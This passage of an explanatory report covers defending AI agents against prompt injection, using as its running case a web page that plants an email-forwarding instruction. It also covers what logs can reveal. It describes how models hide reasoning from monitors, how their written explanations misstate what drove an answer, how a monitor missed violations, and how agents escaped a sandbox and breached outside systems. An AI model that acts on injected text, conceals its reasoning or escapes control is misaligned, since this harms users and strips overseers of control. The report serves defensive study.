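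CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about an entire run, including rules that something must eventually happen. For example, a developer could require an agent that reserves a room to confirm or cancel the reservation before finishing.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that moves the check to before the program starts. The agent writes its actions in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which parts of a program can affect the outside world. Confidential documents arrive in a sealed container, and the agent's program can compare or summarise them only with functions that cannot write a file or use the network. The compiler rejects a program that would send a document out, so no part of that program runs.

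Injected text can still influence the program a TACIT agent writes, as it can influence a CapScope agent's calls. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance from writing programs this way, but developers have to describe the agent's tools in Scala first.

### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's products

Parts of these designs have reached widely used products, mostly as experimental features. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal. Users have to switch it on, and it covers only some tools. The feature keeps one label for the model's whole context, which records whether the context contains untrusted text and who may read it. Before each covered tool call, ordinary code checks the label against a policy.

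Labels can also prevent a leak that involves no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent has read an email from Priya with unannounced sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet. The agent may share a text only with people who could read all of its sources:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent can't send him a reply on its own. It could if Priya had copied him in on the first email.

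In May 2026, Microsoft added similar controls to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. They are based on Fides, a design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model read it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a bug report containing a request to publish a file of secrets. The agent can open the file, but doing so marks its context as private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public material.

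Labels that never expire can block useful work. Once the agent has read a stranger's report, the framework treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless someone removes the report, so the agent needs approval even to correct a typo in the code. Frequent approval requests would bring back the inattention that Anthropic measured with its planted commands.

One weakness of the framework's defaults is that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's results as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead.

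GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in code repositories, filters what an agent can read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes trust levels based on who wrote a text and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. An operator can limit an agent that edits code to material the project has already accepted, and let an agent that sorts bug reports also read those from outside contributors. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, including any visitor's complaint that staff paste in.

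Operators can also let maintainers approve an outsider's report with a label or an emoji, but a maintainer could do so without noticing instructions hidden in the report's source text. The filter tracks private data but does not yet stop it from leaking, so GitHub combines the filter with a sandbox and a firewall. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agents have read-only access by default and make changes only through controlled outputs such as pull requests.

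Google Cloud's agent platform now applies a related idea by comparing an agent's proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Companies can write such rules more easily than CaMeL's policies, which users have to specify and maintain themselves. But something has to interpret the rules, which can introduce errors that don't occur when comparing two labels.

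## What logs and monitors record

Limits on an agent's tools don't prevent every mistake. Suppose the museum agent did forward the user's email, and the user finds it in the sent folder a week later, after someone has edited the museum page. To learn why the agent sent the email, a reviewer has to rely on whatever the harness and the model's server stored at the time.

### Seven records of one session

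Between the page and the user's screen, the session takes seven forms, and a system could store any of them.

| Record | What it can settle in the museum case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Original input (the request as typed, the page as fetched) | whether the page contained the forwarding sentence that day, even in a hidden comment | whether the harness passed that part on |
| Structured request (the list of messages) | whether the sentence was in the list, under which role, and which tools the model could call | what the server added, dropped or rearranged |
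| Templated string | where each message began and ended in the text the server built | whether a typed marker became a reserved token |
| Token IDs | exactly what the model read | where the text came from |
| Raw output | what the model wrote, including any malformed call | whether anything ran |
| Parsed tool calls and results | which email call ran, when, and who or what approved it | wording that the parser repaired or ignored |
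| Displayed conversation | what the user could have noticed | hidden text, folded steps and role labels |

Comparing neighbouring records can locate a fault. If the original page contains the sentence but the structured request does not, the harness removed it while simplifying the page, so the sentence can't have caused the fault. If the list of parsed calls has an email call that the raw output lacks, the parser created it. The templated string can't replace the token IDs, because identical strings can reach the model as different IDs. The disputed message in Dwyer's Claude Code session remains unexplained because outsiders have only the displayed conversation.

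Even a complete set of records doesn't establish why the model wrote the call. The reviewer can test whether the forwarding sentence caused it by sending the stored context to the same model many times, with and without that sentence. If the model writes the email call in 14 of 20 runs with the sentence and none of 20 without it, the sentence was very probably the cause. The reviewer can't run this test once the provider retires that version of the model.

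Storing every request in full takes a lot of space, because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 200,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together contain 10.1 million (2,000 × 5,050). A harness can store only what each request adds, which takes about a fiftieth of the space, and rebuild the full requests later. But whenever it summarises or clears old messages, it has to store the new version, or the rebuilt conversation will contain text that was no longer being sent to the model.

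### What a transcript has to get right

In Joshi's catalogue, the transcript is an append-only log from which the harness can rebuild everything else. Several of the catalogue's rules directly affect a later review.

The harness should log any call that can change something before running it. Otherwise it could send an email and crash before recording it. If the call is logged first, the restarted harness finds a call without a result and adds a note that the outcome is unknown and needs checking before anyone repeats the call. Joshi tested this in Crewroom by killing the program four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, the log already contained the call and the model received the note. Crewroom hands each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so a power cut could still erase the latest entries. It also adds the note to calls that had not started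 when the program crashed.

A harness should also never store a reply that broke off as if it were complete, as Crewroom did when it saved the fragment as a finished answer. Under Joshi's rule, a harness may either keep the fragment and mark it as partial or withdraw it entirely. Withdrawing it keeps the conversation tidy for the user, but a reviewer may want to know that an abandoned reply contained the start of an email call, so the harness needs to log the raw output separately.

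After summarising a long conversation, the harness should reload the standing rules from their files rather than rely on the summary's paraphrase, and restore the user's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit. Crewroom passed scripted tests of this, but Joshi noticed that a choice the user makes by clicking an option can disappear, because the harness stores it as a tool result. The reviewer also needs the exact text of the rules that the harness reloaded, because someone may have edited the file afterwards.

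A log can follow all these rules and still contain false entries. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, Crewroom reported it as "aborted before completion", but the command finished in all three trials. Crewroom also reported that another command had timed out after three seconds, but that command finished too. If the email tool behaved like this, the transcript would show an email as cancelled when it had been sent. The reviewer should therefore compare the transcript with records from outside the harness, such as the mail server's.

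Joshi's self-assessment lists 11 passes, 14 failures and 5 untested items. Logging calls before they run passed, and the handling of broken-off replies failed. Restoring rules after a summary was untested because the assessment did not include the scripted tests. The scoring was strict, since a single counterexample failed an item, and the 14 failures come from only twelve observations. But Joshi ran most scenarios once, with scripted replies in place of a real model and no user present, and has not published the harness or the tests. This is one builder's evidence about one program, but it shows that such faults can survive even when the builder is looking for them.

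### Reasoning that a reviewer cannot read

Even a careful log may lack the reasoning behind the email call, because the company that runs the model decides how much of it to release. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists what the companies released, according to their documentation in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full reasoning, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models returned nothing by default. OpenAI returned a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Google's Vertex AI displayed the model's thinking in a console beside the reply.

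The reviewer might know that the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before the email call but have only a one-paragraph summary to read. If the summary doesn't mention the page, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the model never mentioned the page or the summary left it out.

Joshi notes that some reasoning arrives in signed blocks that the harness must send back with later requests. If a service also encrypts the contents, the harness can store and return the block, but only the provider can read it. A team that runs its own open-weight model can log all the reasoning as the model writes it.

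Some services, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, also discard a model's earlier reasoning between turns, so the model can't read it either. According to the note alongside *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, the chat templates of Qwen and Nemotron, two open-weight families, do the same, though recent versions have a setting to keep the reasoning.

According to the note, the reasoning usually seems to survive from one tool call to the next and disappear when the user sends a new message. If so, the museum agent would have its reasoning while it worked, but might have lost it by the time the user asked why it had sent the email. In that case, its answer would be a new explanation based on the same visible conversation that the reviewer can read.

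### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

A complete record of a model's reasoning can still leave out what influenced the model. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

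Both models are old, but the figures help in judging what it means if the museum agent's reasoning never mentions the forwarding sentence. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance that the sentence caused the email at 50%. If the reasoning mentions a real cause 25% of the time and never mentions a false one, finding no mention lowers that chance only to 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875). Under the same assumptions, a mention would show that the sentence did cause the email, but in practice a stated reason can be wrong. When Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, they often made up false justifications.

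Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, also cited by Exame, found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. This makes the explanations look less misleading, but a reviewer who searches the reasoning for a reference to the museum page may still find none.

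The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including their need to write out their working on hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Deciding to forward an email takes far less thought than solving either kind of problem.

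Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when told to. This remains difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both abilities to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

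The model's reasoning is still worth storing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A reviewer can look for leads in the reasoning and check them against the tool calls.

### When the monitor is a language model

People can't read every session, so developers often have a language model do it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Probes check a model's activations for patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

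Reviewer models and investigative agents read through the same interface as the agent they watch. When a monitor reads the full transcript of the museum session, the forwarding sentence enters a second model's context, where again only the labels around each line indicate who wrote it. The monitor's harness determines how to encode any role markers in the transcript and what to cut if the session is too long. To find out why a monitor missed something, a reviewer therefore needs the monitor's input and output as well as the agent's.

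Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the result may be specific to the test. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning exposes problems that the actions don't. AISI warns that models from the same family may miss similar problems.

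*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring through reasoning to work, including that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59% (0.9^5).

Developers can also use stored sessions to test new monitors. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of agents that had escaped their sandbox and, more than 30 hours later, breached Hugging Face's systems. In the replay, the expanded monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the test is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar incidents.

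### How much to keep

David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other services. The log has to include calls that the harness refused, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed calls can reveal it early. If the museum agent's harness refuses three emails to unknown addresses in one week, someone should investigate before a fourth gets through.

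Logging everything creates privacy problems. The museum agent had to read the user's latest email before forwarding it, so a full log contains a message from someone who may not know the agent exists. Logs can also leak. In one of Meged's attacks on Claude Code Action, secrets leaked through a public summary of tool results. Joshi lists unredacted secrets in saved tool output among the faults to look for, and Crewroom has no test that checks whether they are removed.

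A log without the text is safer but explains less. Joshi counted failures in about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom by running a script that read only fixed fields, such as the type of event, from 872 chat files, so nobody had to open a conversation. The script found 38 retried requests and 40 turns the person had stopped. It also found 43 error messages, but they had no error code, so Joshi could not tell what had gone wrong. A log like this for the museum session would show that an email call followed a page fetch, but not why.

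An operator could keep the event log for years and the full text for a month, and allow access only for investigations. A month would have been enough for the museum user, who noticed the email after a week. The harness could also keep a hash of each page after deleting the text. The reviewer could then check whether a copy of the old museum page was exact, but could not recover the page from the hash alone.

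Providers have a commercial reason to withhold raw reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models. Official testers can face restrictions too. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also meant that a monitor from another company, which might not share the blind spots of OpenAI's models, could not read the reasoning.

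With a hosted model, the records of the museum session are split between the harness's operator and the model's provider. The operator can store the page, the structured request, the parsed calls and the display. Only the provider can store the token IDs and the full reasoning, unless it returns them to the operator. If the operator logs each request's identifier, it can ask the provider for the matching records after an incident, but the provider may not have kept them or may be unwilling to share them.
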